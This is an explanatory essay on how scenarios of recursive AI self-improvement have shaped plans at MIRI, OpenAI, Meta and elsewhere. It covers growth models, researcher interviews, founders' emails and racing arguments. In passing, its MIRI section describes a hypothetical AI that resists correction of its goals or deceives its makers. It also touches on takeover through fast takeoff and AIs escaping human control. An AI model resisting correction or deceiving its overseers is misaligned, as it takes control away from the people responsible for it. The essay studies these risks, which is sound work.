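# How scenarios of recursive self-improvement shape planning and decisions about AI development

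## What a recursive self-improvement scenario says and how it can enter a plan

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help design more capable AI systems, which contribute more in turn. The statistician I. J. Good published the idea about sixty years ago, and for most of that time it was speculation because no AI system could do useful research on AI. But by September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic had said that its Claude model was leading about a quarter of the company's research and development under human supervision. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had said that it had built an automated "research intern" and wanted an automated researcher by March 2028.

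Nobody knows how far recursive self-improvement (RSI) will go, but companies, governments and their advisers have still had to decide what to build, which rules to write and when to slow down. Some had a particular RSI scenario in mind when they made these decisions, while others described one without using it to decide. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know the scenario's claims, how much they depend on a few poorly measured numbers, and what would count as evidence that the scenario influenced a decision.

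### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would never need to invent anything else.

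Quotations of the passage usually stop there. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book on the dangers of AI, includes two parts they leave out. Good's sentence about the last invention ends with the proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and his paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The original argument therefore gave reasons both to hurry and to be careful, and people have drawn both policies from it ever since. Good himself may have moved from urgency towards caution. Leslie Pendleton, his assistant for decades, told Barrat that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

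Muehlhauser (2012) traces early versions of the idea in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments. Good described it in 1959, before he had a name for it, and Turing expected in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is too strong. A machine that designs better than any human can surely produce a better successor, but the definition doesn't fix how much better. Suppose the first successor is 10 per cent more capable than its maker, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5, with the gain halving every time. The sequence can run for ever and end up only about a fifth above where it started. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that no explosion need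 follow if new ideas become harder to find, or if some input that AI cannot supply limits progress.

### The vocabulary

The term RSI came into use after Good's paper, and its users disagree about what it means. Some, as Cunningham and colleagues report, apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which includes nearly every technology. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses a wide sense that ranges from cases where people still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes loops whose gains fade out. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) is stricter in requiring that the gains continue along a sequence of systems, each helping to produce the next.

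The wide sense of recursive self-improvement is the more convenient one for following decisions. *Full RSI* is the extreme case, in which a system builds its successor with little or no human involvement. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop as a property of the whole research organisation, including its people. In that model, the loop can be nearly closed while people still take a substantial part, provided they check and absorb the AI's contributions efficiently. A planner who waits for full RSI before acting may therefore act well after progress has sped up.

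An *intelligence explosion* is a very rapid rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement. *Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. A fast takeoff takes days to months, and a slow one takes years. Even a slow takeoff, if it lasted only a few years, would be shorter than the time many governments need to pass a law and begin to enforce it.

### A simple growth model

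How strong does the loop have to be? Ord works through an answer that several recent papers share. It begins with an equation from the economist Charles Jones, who in 1995 modelled the growth of technology as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the returns to research effort. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find.

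Now let AI do the research. If A stands for the efficiency with which AI systems use computing power, then the amount of research labour is the available computing power multiplied by A. Put that in place of L, hold the computing power fixed, and the equation becomes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the proportional growth rate, the percentage by which A rises per month, is proportional to A^(λ−β). As A rises, this rate increases if the returns to effort outweigh the growing difficulty of ideas (λ > β) and decreases if they fall short (λ < β). Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the previous one.

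Take a first doubling of 12 months and two worlds that differ only slightly.

| Doubling | Months, if λ−β = 0.2 | Months, if λ−β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 13.8 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 15.8 |
| 4th | 7.9 | 18.2 |

During the first year, an observer could hardly tell the two worlds apart. After six months, A has risen by about 40 per cent in the accelerating world and 43 per cent in the other, and existing measures of AI capability are much too noisy to separate those figures. The gap is much larger later on. A sixteenfold rise takes 39 months in the accelerating world and 60 in the other, and a thousandfold rise takes a little under six years compared with a little over twenty. A regulator who needs four years to bring a rule into force would be nine months late for the sixteenfold mark in the accelerating world and a year early in the other, but has to choose the timetable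 in the first year, when the two are hard to distinguish.

The model is crude in ways that affect how far to trust it. Its variable A is efficiency, the amount of research work that a given stock of chips can do, and Ord points out that this describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence. Taken literally, the accelerating case reaches infinity after about 93 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this, and he gives a reason to doubt that growth would even head towards it. AI systems improve in steps, and each step requires developers to design a training run, carry it out and put the result to work. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. Unless it shrinks towards zero fast enough, growth can be faster than exponential without heading for infinity at any finite date. Ord suggests that regulators might require the leading developers to report their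 generation times.

Even the milder outcomes are a cause for concern. If AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. A positive β, which means that ideas get harder to find, doesn't rule out acceleration. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even when each improvement takes more work than the last, as long as the supply of work grows faster than the amount required.

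Cunningham and colleagues have tried to estimate whether AI research can now sustain a loop of accelerating self-improvement. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that pools results from many tests. On their figures, multiplying the efficiency of AI algorithms by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index, and growth in research effort has produced roughly equal growth in efficiency. For the loop to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each added point must then raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate that the actual figure since coding agents arrived is about 9 per cent, and they think it has been increasing. They call this a back-of-the-envelope number, and it rests on reported speed-ups among AI engineers and on guesses about how companies divide their budgets. Ord's more basic caution is that, without strong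 assumptions about the shape of the curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm an explosion or rule one out.

### From a scenario to a plan

A *forecast* is a claim about how likely an event is, or when it will happen. A *scenario* is a course of events described for use in planning, and it need not be the most likely one. Good's argument is a scenario because it describes what would follow if someone built the machine. He also made a forecast, that it was "more probable than not" that the machine would arrive within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). The forecast did badly, but the scenario has not been tested, and people still use it.

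Because a scenario describes a possibility rather than predicting it, it is hard to criticise and easy to misuse. A hospital that rehearses for a flood is not predicting one, so a year without a flood does not make the rehearsal a mistake. Critics could reasonably object that a flood is too unlikely to justify the expense, or that the rehearsal prepares staff for the wrong kind of flood. With RSI, people constantly confuse scenarios with predictions. Readers take a detailed scenario for a prediction, partly because detail makes a story feel likelier than it is. When a scenario's dates pass without the events happening, its writers can reply that they were only describing a possibility.

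A scenario of RSI can do three things in a plan. The first is to set a deadline for work, such as a safety method or a treaty, that has to be ready before AI reaches a certain point. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives an example from an interview with a researcher at a leading AI company. The researcher started with the trend that the testing organisation METR had published for the length of task an AI system can complete. Assuming "for my own planning purposes" that this length would double every four months, the researcher estimated that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours. "Then you can put it on a calendar," the researcher said. Five doublings would take 20 months, which, counted from the interviews in August and September 2025, gives a date in spring 2027. That date depends on the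 trend continuing as assumed, and METR may not be able to confirm it, since, as Ord notes, METR says its present tasks cannot measure anything beyond 16 hours.

A scenario can also define a threshold, a level of ability at which somebody must act whatever the date. The planner then doesn't have to predict when AI will reach that level, but does have to decide where to set it. One interviewee, a forecaster, saw no clean solution: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the explosion it is meant to prevent. The time left to respond also depends on the pace of growth. In the growth model, a threshold set at an eightfold rise in A leaves 18 months before the next doubling in the slowing world and under 8 months in the accelerating one, so the same threshold may or may not leave enough time for legislation.

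A scenario can also raise the value of being first. If two developers are on the same curve and one is six months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 at the end of its first year, whether progress is accelerating or slowing. By the fourth doubling, the factor has grown to 1.7 if progress is accelerating and shrunk to 1.2 if it is slowing. A developer that expects acceleration therefore has reason to give up a lot for a six-month lead, and to worry about a rival that has one. One former company researcher in the interviews feared a "winner-take-all" contest whose winner would permanently control the further development of AI. This use of the scenario works against the others, because a developer that is racing has more to lose by honouring a threshold.

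### Telling influence from mention

An executive can bring up RSI to impress investors, and a politician can bring it up to alarm voters, but both may then do what they would have done anyway. Three kinds of evidence help to show that an RSI scenario influenced a decision. The first is a document dated before or at the time of the decision, which rules out an explanation added afterwards. The second is a statement in which the decision-makers give RSI itself, not just fast progress in AI, as their reason. The third is a change of course, in which they started, stopped, moved or funded something they would otherwise have left alone.

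The change of course is the hardest to establish because it requires judging what would have happened without the scenario. Stated reasons can also mislead. Suppose a company keeps its best research model to itself and explains that a system able to speed up AI research is too dangerous to release. The same choice saves scarce computing power for its own staff and denies competitors a useful tool, and participants in the interview study named both motives more often than fear of the technology spreading. A stated reason is stronger evidence when acting on it meant giving up something valuable.

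In a September 2026 announcement quoted by the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI said it did not yet know how to "safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" and did not regard rapid RSI as necessarily something to pursue. The company kept its goal of an automated researcher, so the announcement by itself is evidence of concern about the scenario, but not of a decision based on it.

### What 25 researchers said

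The interviews give the best recent picture of how AI researchers treat the scenario. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 agreed. They found seven of the 25 through publications on topics such as "intelligence explosion" and automated machine-learning research, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and ten through personal networks and earlier participants' recommendations. Of the 25, seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, from doctoral students to professors, three worked elsewhere in industry, and two worked for nonprofits.

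Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed a list of 14 questions. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, and whether companies would release the systems that could do this or keep them. They also asked about risks, "red lines" that should trigger a large response from developers or governments, and whether the participants' colleagues discussed any of this. They followed up by asking whether those discussions were thought experiments or serious planning.

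Twenty of the 25 participants called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common worry, found in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17, participants feared that institutions and human understanding would fall behind. Only six participants raised the concentration of power. Seventeen described the same path, from tools that write code to systems that do research on their own. Participants mostly accepted the feedback loop in the growth model but disagreed about its strength. Only two clearly dismissed the premise that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, most often because of a shortage of computing power. Fifteen participants distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

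The interviewers' definition may have made agreement easier. It referred to "exponential growth in AI capabilities", and in the model growth is exponential when λ equals β, so that every doubling takes the same amount of time. People who expected this and people who expected each doubling to be shorter than the last could both have said yes.

Some of the paper's counts are less certain than they appear. The abstract reports that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve the most capable research systems for internal or government use. In the results section, 20 people gave a clear answer, and only half of them expected companies to keep such systems internal; a fifth expected public release and the rest thought it would depend. The abstract also reports that almost all participants favoured measures based on transparency, while the results identify five who clearly preferred them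 to fixed limits. The first author devised the coding scheme alone, and the team used Claude, a product of one of the companies in the study, to sort the answers behind several of the charts. Recruitment matters most, because although the team sought out contrarians, people who publish on intelligence explosions, or whose friends recommend them as having thought deeply about the subject, are likely to take it more seriously than the average researcher does. The authors do not claim that their findings show a consensus in the field.

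Field and colleagues also found a divide between companies and universities. Most researchers at the leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement. The academics' views varied, and several saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. Every company researcher said that people at work regularly discussed the scenario, and some said that their leaders encouraged this. One academic doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all, and another said that anyone who raised it in a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

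Participants had several explanations for this. Company researchers said that objections they remembered from two and four years earlier had turned out wrong. Another explanation was that academics work in a culture that rewards criticism, and they remember decades of broken promises about AI. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which would produce a divide even if nobody changed their mind. The more sceptical participants added that companies answer to investors and gain from exaggeration. By the test above, regular discussion inside a company still counts as mention rather than influence. The researcher with the calendar came closer to influence, but only over a personal plan.

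## Early plans for a sudden rise in AI ability: the Singularity Institute and OpenAI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was one of the first organisations to make RSI its working plan. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught AI researcher, founded it in July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, built its whole research programme around a fast takeoff. OpenAI began in December 2015 with a broader purpose, but within a month its founders were discussing a fast takeoff as a reason to publish less of their research later. The prospect of a fast takeoff mainly affected OpenAI's decisions about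 how much to share and whether to race.

### The seed AI

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) used "Singularity" to mean the technological creation of a smarter-than-human intelligence. Yudkowsky planned to create this intelligence through a "seed AI", a program that would improve itself until it could "decide what to do next". When the Singularity Institute became a tax-exempt charity, he wrote in *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* that its long-term purpose was to implement the Singularity directly.

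The idea of a seed made the project look affordable. If a program can do most of its own development, its makers only have to write something good enough at programming to get started, and a few people living on donations might manage that. In July 2001 the institute launched Flare, an open-source programming language designed with seed AI in mind. *Singularity Institute* (2011), a reposted encyclopedia entry, reports that the institute later dropped Flare to concentrate on what it called Friendly AI, which meant designing an AI's goals so that it would be benevolent.

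This is one of the clearest cases of influence in the history of RSI. The founders wrote down their reasons at the time, named self-improvement as the mechanism, and spent money on an organisation that would otherwise have had no purpose.

Sources date the institute's turn towards safety differently. Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* says the institute was founded to accelerate AI and focused on its risks from 2005, but the wording of its mission changed only in 2007 and had included "Friendly" from the start. Yudkowsky has written that he first assumed any sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it, which meant that the sooner someone built a seed AI, the better. He then came to believe that a mind could be extremely intelligent and pursue almost any goal, so a seed AI with the wrong goals would be a catastrophe, and speed would only bring it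 closer. But as late as 2011 he still thought building self-improving AI was the best way for humanity to survive with its values intact, provided that somebody solved the problem of its goals first.

### Planning for a single attempt

Engineers normally learn from failure. A designer who gets five independent attempts, each with an even chance of working, will succeed at least once 97 per cent of the time. The institute expected AI developers to get only one attempt. If a seed AI went from modest ability to far beyond human ability in days or weeks, its makers might discover a mistake in its goals only when they could no longer correct it. An AI with the wrong goals would also have a reason to resist correction, because new goals would get in the way of its present ones.

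Testing weaker systems first would not remove the problem, because a program too weak to deceive its makers or rewrite itself thoroughly gives little evidence about one that can do both. The institute therefore wanted results that would hold for systems nobody had built. It turned to mathematics because a proof covers every case that meets its assumptions.

One of its problems concerned RSI directly. Suppose an AI accepts a new version of itself only if it can prove that the new version will act safely. The new version will also choose its actions by proofs, using the same rules of logic, so the old version has to show that whatever those rules prove is true. In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem showing that a consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove.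 The AI therefore cannot show in general that what its successor proves is true. It can approve a successor that reasons with weaker rules, but the rules then weaken with each generation until they are too weak to be useful. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, who called this the Löbian obstacle in 2013, found partial ways around it but no full solution.

Other work dealt with how an agent should make decisions when others can predict it, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not had time to check. A weakness of all this work was that it relied on assumptions about machines that had not been built yet. The institute's researchers often assumed a machine that reasons explicitly and has goals its designers can write down. Developers went on to build neural networks, which learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of data, and whose goals, if they have any,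 nobody can find by reading the code. Defenders of the approach can fairly answer that it aimed to understand the problem rather than to supply a design, but this leaves open how the understanding would reach the people training a real system in the little time that a fast takeoff allows.

### Hanson's objection

In November and December 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thought the shifts from foraging to farming and from farming to industry had each made the economy grow many times faster, and that machine intelligence might do so again, with the world economy doubling in months or less. But he doubted that the growth would happen in one place. Farming and industry had spread through many people who traded with and copied one another, and no single farm or factory had outgrown the rest of the world.

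Hanson argued that one AI project could take over only if it improved itself faster than everyone else combined, while the others were also improving and sharing their improvements. In his closing post he imagined twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective and helping it find the next. Together they would make it about a million times as effective, and he thought even this would be nowhere near enough for a small project to overtake the world. He also expected ability to depend mostly on a large stock of knowledge, which takes time to gather, and much less on a few discoveries about how minds should be organised.

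Yudkowsky replied that economic history was the wrong evidence because farmers and factory owners had improved their tools and institutions but not their brains. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would be changing the ability it used to make improvements. He pointed out that human and chimpanzee brains have much the same design and differ in size by a factor of three or four, yet only humans have been to the Moon. This suggests that a modest change in a mind can make an enormous difference to what it achieves.

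He compared the timing to that of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists in Chicago assembled layer by layer in 1942. Any reaction died out while each neutron produced, on average, slightly fewer than one more, but once the average rose slightly above one, the reaction grew by itself. The growth model has a similar dividing line between slowing and accelerating progress.

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was relying on concepts, such as recursion, that nobody had tested against much evidence, while economists had tested their ideas about growth on many cases. Yudkowsky thought those cases could not include the one that mattered, an AI improving itself. Neither could settle the question by observation in 2008, and they still disagreed when the debate ended.

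Their disagreement matters for planning because the single attempt depends on growth being concentrated as well as fast. If Hanson is right, an AI with bad goals would appear among many other systems of similar ability and the companies and governments using them. It could do great damage, but others could contain it and learn from the failure. Laws and institutions would then deserve more of the effort, and the mathematics of one machine's goals less.

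Later events have partly supported each side. Small teams with a clever program have not led the field, OpenAI concluded in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and several developers have since reached similar levels of ability at similar times. This fits Hanson's view better. In Yudkowsky's favour, one general method, training large neural networks, has produced systems that write, program and do mathematics with far less hand-built knowledge for each task than Hanson expected. One developer could also still pull ahead of the others if it crossed the threshold that Yudkowsky's comparison describes.

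### From mathematics to public argument

MIRI announced in November 2018 that it would keep its new research private by default, partly because it did not want to help anyone build more capable AI. Two years later it reported that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. Yudkowsky grew openly pessimistic about solving the problem in time, and in January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication ahead of technical research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a general-audience book that argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

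The expectation that there would be only one attempt outlasted all of these plans. In the early years it was a reason to get a seed AI's goals right before anyone else built one with the wrong goals. Later, combined with the belief that nobody would get them right soon, it became a reason to stop everyone from building such a machine. The scenario had not changed, but safety had come to look harder. MIRI's critics can still press Hanson's point, because a halt is far easier to justify if the first failure would leave no chance to try again.

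### OpenAI's January 2016 emails

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone whose name is redacted in the published copy emailed OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk to warn that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The email linked to a blog essay on whether AI should be open. Musk forwarded it to Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The emails appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which compiles correspondence released through Musk's lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it.

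Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. He wrote that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", the usual name at the time for a fast takeoff. He argued that if one occurs, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. As AI came nearer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". The "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and it was "totally OK to not share the science", although sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

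OpenAI (2024) published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* to answer Musk's complaint that it had betrayed its founding promise. The body of the post quotes the lines about being less open and Musk's reply, but omits the sentence about a hard takeoff, so it doesn't show why the founders had always expected to share less.

Sutskever's short argument needs several premises, some of which he did not state.

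| Premise | If takeoff is slow |
|---|---|
| A safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one | Weaker, since builders can test and repair |
| Published science saves an unscrupulous group much of the work | Unchanged |
| Such a group has, or can get, enough hardware | Unchanged |
| Nobody can contain its AI once it exists | Much weaker, since others have time to respond |
| OpenAI will see AI coming in time to stop publishing | Stronger, since there is more warning |

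Takeoff speed matters most to whether anyone can contain the unsafe AI. If ability doubles every month, a group six months behind faces a rival 64 times as capable. If it doubles every two years, the rival is only 19 per cent ahead, and several groups working together could probably keep it in check. In March 2016, a fact checker from *Wired* asked whether OpenAI believed in putting the most sophisticated AI into as many hands as possible. Brockman's draft answer defended openness on the assumption of slower growth. Many agents with about the same capabilities, he wrote, "could keep any one bad actor in check". His view is close to Hanson's. Sutskever's hard takeoff, which is close to Yudkowsky's picture, was discussed in private within three months of Brockman's draft.

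Published science can still be dangerous in a slow takeoff, because someone could use a published method to make a weapon or commit fraud. But a developer worried about misuse can judge each release by what it would allow, and the case for a general policy of secrecy is weaker than in a fast takeoff.

Sutskever's plan is also hard to time, because a fast takeoff makes secrecy more valuable but leaves less time to begin it. OpenAI cannot take back what it has published, so any science it shared in the "short and possibly medium term" would still be available to the unscrupulous group. The plan works best if AI progress is gradual at first and then suddenly accelerates, with a period in between when insiders know they are close, but Sutskever didn't say how they would know.

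His view of hardware also mattered to his argument. In February 2016 he wrote that AI was out of reach because researchers lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters were less important. If ideas are scarce, publishing them substantially helps a rival. But emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* show that by July 2017 he was telling colleagues at OpenAI that hardware spending would have to grow exponentially every year, though AI that matched human abilities might take less than $10 billion of hardware in total. Fewer unscrupulous groups can afford that much hardware, so this part of his argument became weaker just as OpenAI's need for investors grew.

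The emails did not clearly change OpenAI's conduct. In a June 2015 message, Altman had already proposed a continuing discussion about "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In a November message, he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Neither message mentions takeoff speed. The willingness to withhold research therefore came before Sutskever's reply, which gave it a specific justification, and OpenAI kept publishing in 2016.

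### The Charter's promise to stop competing

OpenAI turned part of this thinking into public commitments in its 2018 Charter, which defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing, but wanted to share more of its safety research. Sharing safety research improved on Sutskever's email, because a rival who learns how to make AI safe is less dangerous even in a fast takeoff.

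OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The Charter therefore also promised that OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

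The promise makes most sense if a developer slightly behind would still be tempted to cut corners, and if a mistake in the final stage of development would be hard to undo. Both are more likely in a fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, a second developer can arrive a year later and do its own work safely, and customers would benefit from the competition.

The trigger had practical faults. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a competitor was safety-conscious, and would have to estimate that competitor's chances of success, which becomes harder if everyone publishes less. The condition also works badly when there are several leading projects. Suppose three projects each have an independent 40 per cent chance of success within two years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 78 per cent, but none of them meets the condition. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI company, seemed to be the obvious leader,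 and the Charter would have suited that contest better than the crowded field that followed.

OpenAI continued to present the clause as a real safeguard. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it listed the clause among the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on shareholders' returns meant to reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI has never announced that a rival met the clause's condition.

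Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared the Charter with OpenAI's new statement of April 2026 and found that the new statement doesn't mention the promise to step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so the company had not formally withdrawn the promise. In the new statement, *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could include a coordinated delay, but the statement doesn't specify a trigger or commit OpenAI to helping a competitor finish first. OpenAI paused some of its training later in 2026 to improve its own safeguards.

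Altman also described "iterative deployment", in which OpenAI releases successive systems so that society can get used to each level of ability before the next arrives. MIRI, by contrast, assumed a single attempt. Altman called the company's early nervousness about releasing GPT-2, a language model from 2019, "a misplaced worry" that had led it to this approach. Releasing systems in stages lets people learn from mistakes as long as the steps are small and the mistakes can be repaired. It offers much less protection if one step leads to a fast takeoff, and the harmless release of GPT-2 is no evidence about that case because GPT-2 could not improve itself.

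### Meta's letter of July 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published *Personal Superintelligence* on 30 July 2025, nearly ten years after Sutskever's email. He wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves, and that the improvement was "slow for now, but undeniable". In the same letter, he said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

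Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, contrasted this with Zuckerberg's public case for open-source AI the year before and took it as a possible sign that Meta would scale back its open releases. But the letter does not present self-improvement as the reason for more care. It discusses the two several paragraphs apart, and the safety concerns could include misuse of any powerful system. Zuckerberg also did not say how much the systems had improved or describe what they had done. If Meta did believe that a slow loop of self-improvement had begun and might accelerate, Sutskever's argument would be a reason to be careful about releases.

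His next letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026), makes it less likely that the argument was guiding Meta. In it, he argued for distributing superintelligence as widely as possible. He reasoned that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer. The same day, *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg warns against concentration of power* (Sunnetci, 2026) reported the release of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) that anyone can download and run on a home computer. It also reported that Zuckerberg acknowledged the risk of AI systems escaping human control and proposed to reduce it by keeping several competing systems.

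This is the argument Brockman gave in 2016, and it has the same weakness. The lawyers balance one another only if they are about equally good. People with the same model can still run it on vastly different amounts of hardware, as Zuckerberg recognised when he wrote that defenders would have more computing power than attackers. Sutskever worried about an attacker with an overwhelming amount of hardware. Zuckerberg's answer was that society must always give the defenders more. That may be achievable in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the advantage goes to whoever gets there first.

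### Commercial reasons for secrecy

OpenAI's 2016 emails predate its strongest commercial pressures. It was then a nonprofit with no product. By its own later account, it raised less than $135 million from donors and realised only in 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year. Secrecy can serve a company's sales as well as safety, but Sutskever had no investors to please when he foresaw OpenAI becoming less open, which is some evidence that he meant what he wrote about a hard takeoff.

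But competition had been a motive from the beginning. In May 2015 Altman had told Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Sharing research also helped OpenAI hire people away from richer rivals, as Sutskever said in the same message in which he justified sharing less later. At each stage, OpenAI gave safety reasons for doing what a growing laboratory would have wanted to do anyway.

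The two motives became impossible to separate once OpenAI had something to sell. It set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and made a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. When it released GPT-4 that March, it withheld the model's size and training methods from the technical report, citing both competition and safety. Musk's lawsuit did not resolve the matter. His lawyer argued that after the Microsoft deal OpenAI had abandoned open-sourcing and safety to enrich "investors and insiders" (Michigan Public, 2026), but the jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 without ruling on their merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, found that in 2024 OpenAI had cut its mission to a single sentence that no longer mentioned safety. The edit changed OpenAI's wording rather than its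 conduct, but outsiders now have one less promise to hold the company to.

At Meta, the commercial explanation is simpler. According to Griffin and Wagner's *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, the company invested heavily in its open Llama models, which "ultimately underwhelmed Silicon Valley", and then hired a new team to build models it could keep to itself and charge for. This change came at about the same time as the 2025 letter. By August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were the clear leaders, Meta was releasing an open model again and promising to release the weights of a version of its stronger Muse Spark. Matt Lane, a lawyer at the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open AI, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems designed by Meta.

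A company trying to catch up can use open releases to attract developers and push down its rivals' prices, while a leader has more to lose by sharing. These incentives explain OpenAI's early openness and later secrecy, and Meta's return to open models, at least as well as any view about takeoff does. If concern about self-improvement had driven Meta's caution in 2025, progress in automated AI research over the following year should have made the company more cautious. MIRI is better evidence that expecting a fast takeoff can lead an organisation to keep its work secret, because it had no product to protect when it stopped publishing by default in 2018.

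## The argument for racing: Situational Awareness, export controls and deterrence

One response to the prospect of a fast takeoff is to keep research secret, and another is to try to finish first. People who favour racing argue that whoever first automates AI research will gain a decisive lead in AI, one so large that rivals can no longer catch up or resist. In its Charter, OpenAI treated a race of this kind as a danger to avoid. By 2025 others were citing the prospect of a fast takeoff in arguments about which chips American companies should sell to China and whether governments would sabotage one another's data centres.

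### The decisive-lead argument

A commercial version of the argument appeared in Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors. Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles", according to a TechCrunch report quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025).

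The quoted prediction includes no explanation of why the leaders would pull away. Anthropic called its planned model an algorithm for "AI self-teaching", but TechCrunch connected the phrase with constitutional AI, a training technique that is very different from a model designing its successor. The leaders might pull away simply because they had the most money. The prediction was also part of a sales pitch to investors, who would pay more for a share in a company that nobody could catch. By August 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were the two clear leaders, but Anthropic had not pulled away from OpenAI.

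Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He expected AI to match human researchers by about 2027. Companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which would compress a decade of progress in algorithms, a gain of at least 100,000-fold, into a year or less. The resulting superintelligence would then develop weapons. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that if this happened quickly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months might separate roughly human-level systems from far superior ones.

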